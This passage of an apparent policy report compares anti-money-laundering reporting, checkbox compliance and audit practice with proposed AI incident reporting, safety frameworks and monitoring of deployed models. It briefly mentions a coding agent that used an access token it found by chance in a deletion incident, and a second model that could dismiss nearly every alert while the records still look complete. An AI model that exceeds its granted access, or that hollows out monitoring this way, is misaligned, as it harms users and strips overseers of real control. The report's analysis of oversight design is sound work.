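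The tax authority's criminal investigators have the best figures on their own cases. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the investigations in which they recommended prosecution in fiscal years 2023 to 2025 had a main subject who appeared in at least one report. The report did not necessarily help, because anyone who runs a cash business may have dozens of CTRs. A stricter measure is the share of investigations that began with a report, which was 11.7% in 2025. Nearly nine in ten of those began with a SAR.

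These figures are compatible with GAO's. Suppose police have 100,000 cases and each draws on five reports from an archive of 20 million. Every case has used the archive, yet 97.5% of the reports remain unread. Both sides can therefore quote accurate numbers, because one measures the share of reports that police use and the other measures the share of cases that use reports.

An archive of reports can also reveal patterns. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports linked to suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, with about $12.7 billion in associated activity. The reports covered victims in all 50 states and made up roughly 0.3% of the SARs that institutions filed over the same 28 months. A single bank would have seen only a few customers sending their savings abroad. The $12.7 billion is the amount institutions flagged, and FinCEN did not establish that criminals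 stole all of it.

A month earlier FinCEN had analysed 67,540 reports linked to suspected human smuggling. According to Orrick's *FinCEN analysis finds financial institutions flagged $4.9B in suspected human smuggling activity* (2026), the annual number fell by 62% in 2025, as illegal border crossings also fell sharply. This is some evidence that reports follow real events, but they also follow official attention, because banks look harder for what FinCEN has just warned them about.

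The archive argument is stronger for SARs than for CTRs. GAO's 2024 study surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access, and 60% replied. An estimated 91% called CTRs important, but 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with SARs instead. The tax investigators traced only about 35 cases a year to CTRs, or about one for every 590,000 filed. They still objected to GAO's suggestion that a higher threshold would not necessarily reduce the reports' value.

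An authority can also search records without collecting them. Under a programme called 314(a), FinCEN sends banks the names of people whom investigators reasonably suspect of laundering or terrorism, and the banks check their own records. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN made 1,065 requests covering 6,883 people and companies, and received 64,259 matches. An AI authority could ask every developer whether its agents had ever used an access token they found by chance, as one did in the PocketOS deletion. The developers would keep the logs, and the authority would not need a copy of millions of private conversations. This would work only if developers kept their logs long enough and searched them honestly.

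### Attempts to cut the volume

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance meant to free banks from some of their habits in filing SARs. Under the guidance, a bank does not have to file just because cash transactions are close to $10,000, unless it has reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding a CTR. The florist's bank would still have to file, because the money also went abroad and the florist could not explain it.

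The guidance also covered activity that continues after a first report. Under the timetable from NCUA (2025), the regulator of credit unions, if a bank detects the activity on day 0 and files by day 30, the next 90-day period ends on day 120 and a follow-up report is due by day 150. A bank also does not have to document a decision not to file. This removes one incentive for defensive filing, because closing a case no longer has to require more paperwork than reporting it. According to FinCEN (2025), the Treasury wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

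The guidance does not change the penalties, so a cautious bank may keep filing as before. FinCEN's latest annual count covers a year that ended nine days before the guidance came out, so it cannot show whether the guidance worked.

Changing the thresholds would have a more predictable effect. Two bills in Congress would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and the main SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000, and adjust both for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), whose owner, the American Bankers Association, supports the bills. A House committee has approved one of them, and U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) lists its last action as 19 March 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was considering higher thresholds and might also take account of how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS's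 *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026)).

Raising the reporting thresholds would reduce currency transaction reports (CTRs) much more than suspicious activity reports (SARs). FinCEN calculated for GAO's 2020 report that doubling both thresholds would have cut CTRs by 65% in 2018 but SARs by only 21%. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, points out that FinCEN's April 2026 proposal to reform bank programmes includes neither changes to the reports nor better information on how law enforcement uses them.

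Officials also keep asking for more reports. In the same month that Bessent discussed higher thresholds, FinCEN urged banks to report more cryptocurrency scams, according to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*. FinCEN's renewed order for remittance firms near the Mexican border sets the reporting threshold at just $1,000, as Morrison Foerster note. Each request may be sensible, but the total grows unless officials drop an old request when they add a new one.

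### Reports that cost almost nothing to write

FinCEN once estimated that a compliance officer needed between half an hour and three hours to complete a suspicious activity report, which a language model can draft in seconds. In June 2026, two senior House Republicans urged FinCEN to let banks use AI throughout their anti-money-laundering programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026).

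Takáts warned in 2006 that technology would make reporting cheaper and so encourage over-reporting. In the invented example, where a report costs $100, any fine between $176,000 and $8.9 million produces useful reports. If the cost falls to $1, the fine must be between about $57,000 and $89,000, and a regulator could easily set it outside that range. If a report costs less than about 63 cents, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything.

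AI can help the authority too. If software could rank 500 reports as well as the banks once selected 50, the extra reports would do little harm. But the software would have only what the bank wrote, and a model can make a weak suspicion read like a strong one. Requiring banks to submit the underlying transactions in a standard form, with a short statement from a named employee explaining the suspicion, would help. Writing the statement would preserve some of the effort that makes people think before they file.

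AI developers would flood authorities with reports sooner than banks, because a monitoring model that flags a session could also write and send the report without human involvement. If developers had to report every suspicion, this would be the cheapest way to comply.

### Too many AI reports, or too few?

For now, AI authorities almost certainly have too few reports, partly because two of the main reporting duties do not yet apply in practice. Even the 80 or more incidents that California alleges at OpenAI would be few by banking standards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news stories, took years to pass 1,000 incidents, which it did in 2025, while FinCEN receives that many SARs in about two hours.

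In Takáts's terms, AI reporting is on the rising part of the curve, where more pressure to report should produce more information. The Italian results also support applying pressure, through inspections and some consequence for companies that fail them. Worrying about a flood of reports at this stage could give developers an excuse not to report.

The number of reports could rise quickly if the law made suspicion the trigger for reporting. The coding agent in the earlier example would produce nearly 4,000 reports a year, and fifty similar products would produce almost 200,000. A new authority with twenty investigators, each able to complete 25 cases a year, could look into 500 a year. Preparing for this is easier before the reports arrive, because agencies get used to having an archive and resist cuts to it, as the dispute over CTRs shows.

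### Designing a reporting system for AI

A limit on reports should match the number of cases the authority can investigate. It should not apply to deaths, serious injuries or the short list of hazards that a company must always report. For other suspicions, the authority could ask each company to rank its cases every quarter and send full files on only the top few. With 500 investigations a year and 40 companies, that would be about three files per company each quarter, with more for companies whose products carry more risk. Ranking also lets the authority see how a company's cases compare, which a simple yes or no does not show. A dishonest company could hide an embarrassing case by ranking it low, so inspectors should also pull some files at random from the bottom of the list.

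The authority should review its thresholds every year. Inflation took half a century to reduce the real value of the currency transaction report (CTR) threshold to a seventh of its original value. But if the use of AI agents doubled every year and their fault rate stayed the same, the number of reports would grow thirty-two-fold in five years.

Grouping reports of the same fault would reduce the volume further. If a fault shared by every copy of a model appeared 200 times a day in total, it would produce 73,000 separate reports a year. One report with a running count, a few typical logs and a list of affected deployments would be more useful. But grouping can also obscure information. Under the CTR rules, banks must combine a day's related cash transactions, and one bank described reports with more than 750 parties. Officials told GAO that such reports can mix unrelated transactions and make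 it harder to trace the money. AI reports should therefore be grouped by suspected cause, and investigators should be able to split a group if they find that it contains two different faults that look alike.

Several deployers may also report the same fault without knowing that others have. More than 7,200 American financial institutions have registered to share information about suspected laundering, but only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports in 2025 mentioned such sharing. An AI authority should therefore not rely on companies to find each other. It could give each suspected fault a public reference number, so that the next deployer to see it can add to the existing report.

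Companies also need to hear what happened to their reports. American banks rarely do, partly because the police do not know themselves. GAO estimated that only 13% of agencies track their use of CTRs, and two of the 23 agencies that described their tracking measured results such as convictions. Congress requires the Justice Department to report every year on what bank reports contribute, but the department's second annual report gave no results for CTRs. GAO made two recommendations in 2022 for improving the data, and the department had carried out one of them by July 2024.

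The authority can give companies feedback without revealing an investigation. Each quarter, it could tell a company how many of its reports led to a confirmed fault, matched a known one, lacked essential information or were of no use. Engineers could use these results to adjust their detectors. Results should also be easier to establish than in banking, where a conviction may take years, because a developer can often reproduce a fault and show that a correction removed it.

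Penalties are the hardest part to copy. Takáts favours lower fines because an honest bank is reporting somebody else's crime. An AI developer would be reporting on its own product, so a low fine could leave it with little reason to make the product safe. The law can separate liability for harm from the duty to report. A developer would pay for the harm its model caused whether or not it reported the case, but substantially less if it reported promptly. It would face a separate penalty for hiding a case or failing to look for one, but none for a reasonable judgment that later proved wrong. Inspectors would assess that judgment from the records the developer had at the time.

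Charging a fee for each report would be a mistake while reports are scarce. Later, a company that sent hundreds of useless reports could lose some of its places in the quarterly ranking until it chose better ones to send. Supervisors would also have to stop treating a fall in a company's reports as evidence of neglect, because a developer that had fixed its worst fault would have less to report.

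## Checkbox compliance: programmes that exist but do not work

Supervisors count a bank's reports because they cannot see how much laundering the bank stops. A bank can do well on counts like this and still stop very little laundering. Checkbox compliance means following the required procedures without achieving their purpose, and it can happen even when everyone in the organisation is honest and works hard.

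Suppose an agency's staff phone 50 people a week who gave up on its benefits assistant before sending their claims, to find out whether the assistant is putting off people who qualify. Staff always ring during working hours and only four people answer, but the log records 50 completed calls and the manager reports that the safeguard is running at 100%. This is checkbox compliance, whereas it would be fraud if staff had invented the calls. If the agency paid for only ten calls a week, the safeguard would be underfunded, and anyone who read the log could see it. If a software bug left out everyone who gave up on the first page, that would be an honest error, and staff would presumably fix it when they found it. Checkbox compliance can last much longer because nothing in the log looks wrong.

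Real cases often combine checkbox compliance with other failures, but some are clearly a different problem. In June 2026 US prosecutors reached an agreement with EagleBank over a willful failure to establish an effective programme, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). Prosecutors said the bank had knowingly allowed some of the conduct at issue, so better checklists would not have helped.

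### Why supervisors inspect procedures

Nobody knows how much criminal money passes through the florist's bank, so an examiner cannot tell a programme that catches 40% of it from one that catches 10%. Examiners can see whether the florist's file is complete, so that is what they inspect, and the bank learns to spend its compliance budget on files. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when part of a job is easy to measure and part is hard, stronger rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from the rest. If the same staff handle paperwork and monitoring, stricter inspection of the paperwork can therefore make the monitoring worse.

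Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described the inspectors' side of this in *The Audit Society* (1997), his book on Britain's "audit explosion", in which hospitals, schools and universities became subject to inspections borrowed from financial auditing. The auditors could rarely judge surgery or teaching, so they checked each organisation's system for checking itself, which Power calls the "control of control". The organisation first had to create records that an auditor could follow.

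Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. In "decoupling", a special department deals with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In "colonisation", the audit's values spread, and people start to prefer work that leaves a record. The clerk at the florist's bank who types "market stall" into the box for the customer's explanation, and never asks for the lease, is an example of colonisation. Power also noticed that when an audited organisation fails, people usually demand more auditing. The aims of an audit are vague enough that few failures count against auditing itself.

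The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but included little detail on what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating what Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, called symbolic structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these changed how people were treated and some did not, but they looked much the same from outside. Judges then began to accept the structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman and colleagues found this deference growing in a sample of about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Edelman called the whole process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that the law regulates end up defining what it means.

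Neither theory requires anyone to be cynical. Edelman's personnel managers mostly believed in their grievance procedures. Such sincerity makes checkbox compliance hard to punish, because the people responsible can show that they did what everyone understood the rules to require.

### FATF's two scores

Since 2013, FATF has assessed countries on both technical compliance and effectiveness. Assessors check technical compliance by looking at whether a country has adopted the laws and powers in each of the 40 Recommendations. They then judge how well the country achieves each of eleven outcomes in practice, such as good supervision or the confiscation of criminal money. Effectiveness on each outcome is rated high, substantial, moderate or low.

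FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its Recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. But of the 120 countries assessed, only about 10% had effective supervision, and 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other private firms prevented laundering. While 52% had adequate laws on company ownership, only 9% were substantially effective in this area. FATF complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and do not focus on results.

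The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. FATF updated the technical scores whenever a country passed a new law, but took the effectiveness scores from the original evaluations, some of which were eight years old. A country that had reformed its supervision in the meantime would get credit for the law but not for any results. New laws also take time to work, as FATF acknowledges. And an effectiveness rating is the judgment of visiting assessors, who rely partly on documents the country chooses to show them.

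### The evaluation of the United States

FATF (2026) evaluated the United States based on a visit in March 2026 and published the result on 1 December. The American system was more effective than the country's laws would suggest. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, reports high or substantial ratings on nine of the eleven outcomes (82%) and satisfactory ratings on 30 of the 40 Recommendations (75%). The failures on the other two outcomes were both serious, so the Treasury and the press could each quote the evaluation truthfully. The Treasury's headline was about FATF recognising the system's effectiveness, while the press mostly reported the gaps.

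FATF used to rate supervision and preventive measures (what banks and other firms do themselves) as separate outcomes. *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) rated both as moderate. FATF now rates the two together, once for the financial sector and once for the non-financial sector, so the 2016 and 2026 ratings are not directly comparable. In 2026 the financial sector was one of the nine successes, and FATF counted the core of its supervision as a strength. The rating for the non-financial sector was low because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies still have no comprehensive duties. A combined rating cannot show whether good supervisors are making up for bad banks.

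The United States was rated low for results on ownership transparency in both 2016 and 2026, although its score for technical compliance rose two grades and then fell one in under three years. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the relevant Recommendation from non-compliant to largely compliant, partly because of the new Corporate Transparency Act, according to JD Supra. Companies had begun reporting their owners under the Act only that January. The Treasury then exempted domestic companies, and the 2026 evaluation lowered the score to partially compliant. Pycraft quotes the assessors' estimate that about 11,700 foreign companies a year will report, compared with the 32 million companies originally meant to report.

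According to the assessors, American investigators can still identify company owners in complex cases, but the information is scattered and slow to obtain. Investigators can work backwards from a suspect but cannot easily search for suspicious companies. The United States now has three years to carry out FATF's main recommendations, including ending the exemption for US persons.

### Bank of America

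Bank of America had internal controls, a compliance officer, independent testing and staff training, but in December 2024 the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) found deficiencies in all four. The bank also had software that monitored transactions and raised alerts, but it had set the wrong thresholds for deciding which alerts to investigate, and it had too few investigators. The OCC had already told the bank about a problem with its customer due diligence, and the bank had not made acceptable progress on it. Bank of America neither admitted nor denied these findings.

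The first two faults can hide each other. If a high threshold sends investigators only the cases they have time for, the bank has no backlog, and a manager looking at the figures will think there are enough investigators.

On 13 October 2026, Bank of America admitted, in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), to willful violations. Regulators said it had failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions and had reported more than $5 billion in suspicious activity late or not at all (Brown, *Bank of America hit with $1.2 billion penalty over money laundering allegations*, 2026). FinCEN's penalty was $1.2 billion, including credit for the OCC's $750 million (MLex, *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*). In this area of law, "willful" can mean reckless, so the admission does not imply that anyone wanted to help launderers.

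Officials also said that the bank had put revenue first, limited its compliance resources, and sometimes relied on the police and other outsiders to find suspicious activity. That sounds more like underfunding than checkbox compliance. The bank replied that it had spent billions on technology and assigned thousands of employees to financial crime. Both accounts can be true of a bank this large, and the size of a budget is weak evidence of whether the alert thresholds are right.

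The OCC's 2024 order shows how Power's cycle works. The bank had to appoint a compliance committee that met at least quarterly and kept minutes, write an action plan within 90 days, and send the board regular progress reports. Twenty-two months later, regulators said significant problems remained. But the order also included requirements that paperwork alone could not satisfy, such as periodic tests of the thresholds and a lookback, in which an outside consultant reviews old transactions. The lookback is probably the most valuable requirement, since it produces a count of failures.

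A firm can easily record a promised repair and then forget it. UBS Financial Services, a broker, paid $14.5 million in 2018 in a case partly about faults in its automated monitoring. It then left more than 50,000 foreign-currency transfers, worth over $10 billion, unmonitored, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, and paid another $125 million in August 2026. At Bank of America, a known flaw in the software that scored groups of alerts went uncorrected for years, and the SEC fined the bank's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, $7.5 million for it in June (InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*). Merrill Lynch neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

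### TD Bank and Monzo

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to money-laundering conspiracy and related offences, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to several American authorities. The OCC found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in the bank's transaction monitoring. The bank had monitoring software with written scenarios for what to flag, but it did not cover domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and several other kinds of payment. The Justice Department calculated that 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

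TD's executives held the compliance budget flat while the bank grew, and staff repeatedly warned them about the gaps. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one with help from branch employees. The case is partly about underfunding and partly about crime, but the monitoring system is an example of checkbox compliance. An examiner who asked whether alerts were being closed on time could have received a good answer that covered only the 8% of transaction volume the system monitored.

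Monzo, a British bank that operates through a phone app, is the clearest example of the three. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined it £21.1 million in July 2025, mostly for weak controls between 2018 and 2020, when it was growing very fast. When Monzo asked new customers for an address, some gave Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. The bank opened their accounts anyway, because it treated the address step as complete once the customer had filled in the field.

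In August 2020 the FCA had Monzo agree not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls. Monzo opened more than 34,000 such accounts over the next two years because the systems meant to apply the restriction did not work properly.

A simple check of results would have exposed each of these failures. TD could have measured what share of the money its software monitored. Monzo could have sorted the addresses and looked at the most common ones. Investigators at Bank of America could have read a few hundred alerts just below the threshold. None of these checks is expensive. However, regulators publish orders about banks that failed, so these cases cannot show how common such failures are, or how many routine-looking programmes work well.

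### Judging programmes by effectiveness

American regulators now say they want to judge programmes by their results. FinCEN, the OCC and two other agencies proposed new programme rules in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The rules would shift supervisors' attention from isolated faults to "significant or systemic" ones. Banks would also have to build FinCEN's priorities into their risk assessments, as Morrison Foerster explains.

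This should reduce some checkbox compliance. If examiners no longer criticise a missing signature in a pensioner's file, the bank can move the person who checks signatures to more useful work. All three banks above would still have been in trouble, because a problem affecting 92% of transaction volume is not isolated.

The objection is that the proposals would weaken enforcement, because a systemic failure usually looks isolated when somebody first finds it. Suppose an examiner pulls 50 suspicious activity reports and finds that the bank filed two of them late. With a sample that small, the true share of late reports could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to nearly 14% (a 95% confidence interval). At a bank that files 20,000 reports a year, that is between 100 and about 2,700 late reports. The examiner can narrow that range only by pulling more reports, and a rule that plays down isolated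 faults gives the bank an argument against letting the examiner continue.

Edelman's work suggests a slower danger, because "effective" is as open to interpretation as "discrimination" was in 1964. Banks and their consultants will produce documents to show that their programmes are effective, such as a risk assessment that follows FinCEN's priorities in order, and examiners may come to accept these documents in place of actual results.

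The objection is a good reason to revise the proposals, but not to abandon them. A small fault could carry no penalty but still give the examiner the right to investigate how far it extends. Banks could also report a few results that are hard to produce by paperwork alone, such as the share of transactions their software covers and what a yearly sample of alerts below the threshold turned up. Without measures like these, the new test depends on supervisors noticing systemic failures early, and at TD they missed them for six years.

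### What AI developers publish

AI developers publish three main kinds of document about safety. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if a model has them. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests run on it. In a risk report, which some developers now publish periodically, the company argues that its models are acceptably safe at the time of writing.

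Developers began writing frameworks in 2023, before the three American state laws required them. This is close to the process Edelman described, because the companies designed the structure that the law now accepts as compliance. It was also a reasonable way to start, since legislators knew less than developers about what to require.

These are typical statements, in invented wording:

| Statement | What an outsider could check |
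|---|---|
| "We publish a risk report every six months" | Whether it came out on time, though not whether it is any good |
| "The model scored 71% on this public test" | The score, with access to the same model version, tools and settings |
| "We ran 40 safety evaluations before release" | Nothing, unless the company publishes the results; a process ran |
| "Our safety committee approved the release" | Nothing; the number of releases it had delayed or refused would be more informative |
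| "Our monitor covers every session of our coding agent" | Nothing from outside; an auditor with the logs could check it in a day |
| "We respond promptly to serious alerts" | Nothing, even for an auditor, until "promptly" has a number |
| "We consider the remaining risk low" | The reasoning, if the report gives its evidence and says what would change the conclusion |

A promise can be precise and still be impossible for outsiders to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. The research team disbanded within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Nobody outside the company could have seen this happening, because OpenAI did not publish how it allocated its computing power.

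Sometimes an outsider can catch a discrepancy by comparing two documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Whoever was right, the dispute was possible only because the framework's requirements were fairly definite.

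California forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, which gives them a reason to make their next commitments vaguer. A careful lawyer will recommend promising to review serious alerts "as appropriate" rather than within four hours, because the vaguer promise is hard to break. Developers can also revise their frameworks, as long as they publish the change and a justification. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to regular risk reports, and in the same revision dropped an earlier commitment to stop training more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping would achieve little if competitors carried on. A company that fully follows its current framework may therefore be keeping a weaker promise than the one it made before.

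Risk reports are the most promising of the three documents because they require an argument. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning. Readers learn more from an argument reviewed in this way than from a list of completed tests. But risk reports could also become a checkbox exercise if staff copy most of each one from the last.

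Automation could produce convincing records with very little review behind them. Willkie (2026) reports that in May 2026 the OCC took action against a bank whose automated triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that people should have examined. Each of those alerts had an outcome on file. An AI developer whose second model dismisses nearly everything that the first model flags would have equally complete records, and could truthfully write in a system card that it reviews 100% of alerts.

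The American laws could require each framework to state a few numbers: the share of each high-risk product's traffic that people or software monitor, the typical time from alert to human review, and how many releases the company changed or delayed because of a safety finding. Companies would learn to game these numbers too. For example, a developer might announce an ambitious release date so that it could later report a delay. But a false number is easier to expose than a vague sentence, and legislators can replace a measure that is no longer informative.

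### Independent audits

Illinois is the first American state to require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028. The strongest argument for audits is that auditors can see a company's logs, which make it easy to test several statements in the table that an outsider could never test. Suppose a developer says that people review at least 99% of serious alerts within a day. If an auditor picks 300 of those alerts at random and finds that all were reviewed on time, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the claim is true. An auditor can also compare what a company tells the public with what its engineers tell each other.

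Independent testing has a discouraging record in banking, however. It has been compulsory in American banks' programmes for decades, yet the OCC found it deficient at Bank of America and at TD, and weak at the bank with the automated triage. The failures went on for years despite the testing. A bank may use its own employees as testers if they are separate from the compliance staff, and outside auditors depend on the bank for next year's fee.

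There is good evidence that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and these auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

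Ziosi and colleagues recommend two of the same reforms for AI, pooled funding and assigned auditors. The third, repeating the measurement, is harder to transfer. A second team can take another reading from the same chimney, but "we consider the remaining risk low" is a judgement, not a measurement that can be repeated. Parts of an AI audit can be repeated, though. A second auditor can rerun a saved version of the model or, without seeing the first verdicts, reread a hundred alerts that the company closed as harmless. If the second auditor thinks twenty of them needed investigation, the company has a problem, however thorough its documentation.

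If the Illinois auditors check mainly whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily, and its customers may take the pass as proof of safety. Power would expect this, and a public certificate could then be worse than none. There is also a shortage of people who understand frontier models and work outside the companies that build them. Some auditors will have left one developer to audit another, and may hope to go back.

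The audit is still worth having if it tests a few results directly. An auditor of the coding agent should be able to choose a day the company did not expect, count the sessions the company's monitor actually read, and have somebody else reread a sample of the dismissed alerts. One page of those figures would be more useful than a long report confirming that the company has a monitoring policy, an owner for it and a schedule for reviewing it.

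## Effectiveness: what due diligence has achieved and how to measure it

An auditor can learn whether a company's monitor works by rereading dismissed alerts, but this won't show whether the monitor makes anyone safer. People who call due diligence a success may mean any of four things.

| Success | In banking | For a deployed model | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures followed | Staff asked for a passport | Staff reviewed the alert on time | Yes, though the firm's own records can flatter it |
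| Reports used | Police opened the report | An engineer looked into the report | Yes, if recipients keep track, and few police agencies do |
| Culprits caught | A court convicted a launderer | Engineers confirmed a fault and corrected it | The number, yes; the share, only if somebody knows the total |
| Harm reduced | Less trafficking or fraud | Fewer deleted databases or misled claimants | Rarely in banking, more often for models |

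The third row is easy to misread. If police catch 50 launderers one year and 60 the next, the police may have become better at catching them, or there may have been twice as many launderers.

### Researchers posing as customers

The best evidence on the first row comes from researchers who tried to break the rules themselves instead of relying on firms' records. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to firms that set up companies for clients, reaching 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company and some privacy, and nearly all asked which identity documents the firm would need. International rules require that authorities be able to trace a company's real owner, which in practice depends on these firms asking for identification.

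The researchers assigned each customer's profile at random. Low-risk customers came from countries like Norway and Australia. Some of the others lived in countries with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement, while others came from countries like Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Another group looked harmless but offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

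Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The main international sample, which included few American firms, gave these results:

| Customer | Emails | No reply | Firm wanted no ID | Firm wanted certified ID | Certified ID, as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 45% | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 9% | 15% | 33% |
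| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 5% | 15% | 37% |
| Offered extra payment | 381 | 50% | 6% | 14% | 28% |

Risky customers got fewer replies, but firms that did reply asked them for certified documents about as often as they asked other customers. A risk-based system should have produced many more checks in the second and third rows. The last column is less reliable than the others because firms that answered a suspicious email may differ from those that answered an ordinary one.

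Firms in tax havens followed the international standard for identifying customers much more often than firms in rich countries. Among American firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification. The United States did not regulate such firms, however, so many of them were ignoring the standard without breaking American law.

Some firms that offered by email to set up a company might still have asked for a passport before doing so. Most of the firms that did not reply were probably not screening out risky customers, because the vast majority also ignored a harmless follow-up from the researchers.

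In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of stricter rules. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second list of firms was larger and the industry had changed, so compliance may not have actually declined, but there is no sign that it improved.

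*Behavioural Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports a follow-up test of about 5,000 banks. This time the companies were real, registered in places of varying risk, and the emails contained no false statements. Banks answered 22.7% of 15,563 requests for an account. They were somewhat more likely to ignore or refuse a company linked to Pakistan, or one whose owner insisted on secrecy. They did not check risky customers more closely than safe ones. The researchers had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars had expected banks to be much more sensitive to risk.

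The amount of money on offer made little difference either. In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest that banks follow standard routines rather than weigh each customer's risk and reward. The experiment covered only the first exchange of emails, so a bank might have looked harder at a customer who applied. It also did not test how well the banks monitor accounts once they are open.

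### Before and after the rules tightened

FATF sets the order of its country evaluations years in advance, so the date of an evaluation should have little to do with local crime. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) therefore compares countries under evaluation with countries waiting their turn. Most countries tighten their rules around an evaluation. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 31%, or by 37% in another version of the paper's abstract. Drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud showed no measurable change over four years. Trade between countries fell by about 4%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%.

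The finding on crime does not mean that the rules failed, because four years is a short time and the crime data are poor. Better enforcement can also leave the number of recorded cases unchanged. If trafficking fell by a fifth while the share that police detected rose by a quarter, the two effects would cancel out.

American anti-money-laundering enforcement tightened sharply in 2012, the year HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) compares counties that the federal government had designated as drug-trafficking areas with other counties. Compliance cost small banks about 0.83% of their assets, ten times the share it cost large banks. Small banks withdrew from the designated counties and large banks replaced them, so total lending there did not fall noticeably relative to other counties. There was no noticeable effect on crime in FBI figures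 for 2010 to 2016.

Banks filed disproportionately more suspicious activity reports from the designated counties. The large banks may have caught more laundering, filed more reports to protect themselves, or taken on more criminals as customers because they thought themselves too big to prosecute. Ağca and colleagues cannot tell which, because any of the three could raise the number of reports.

### Money that moved elsewhere

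Criminals who lose one way to move money may find another. In Colombia, bank deposits fell in areas with heavy drug trafficking after the government introduced new anti-money-laundering controls in 2008, according to *Drug Money and Bank Lending* by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams. The controls evidently changed what people did with their money, but the missing deposits may have gone into cash, property or another country. Banks that had relied on those deposits also lent less elsewhere, which hurt businesses with no connection to drugs.

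Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program* gives two clearer examples. When banks in tax havens had to identify the owners of accounts, deposits fell by 11% to 22% as people looked for safer places. When Britain required Scottish limited partnerships, which were popular with launderers, to name their owners, new registrations fell by more than 70%. Neither figure measures how much laundering stopped.

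Brookings researchers also re-examined a rule that had seemed to work. From 2016, FinCEN required title insurers in Manhattan and Miami, and later in 20 other counties, to report who was behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. An early study found that such purchases fell by 66%. The Brookings researchers traced most of that result to companies missing from the data, and found no significant fall once they added them back. They found no systematic evidence that buyers had switched to trusts or paid just under the reporting threshold. They suspect the main reason is weak enforcement. FinCEN did not begin examining the insurers for three years, and nobody had to verify the names that buyers gave.

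Ağca and colleagues checked whether dirty money had moved into bars, restaurants and other cash businesses in the designated counties, but found that those businesses shrank. House prices there rose, which could mean that criminals had switched to property. However, prices rose more in poorer neighbourhoods, which is more consistent with easier credit than with criminals buying expensive homes with drug money.

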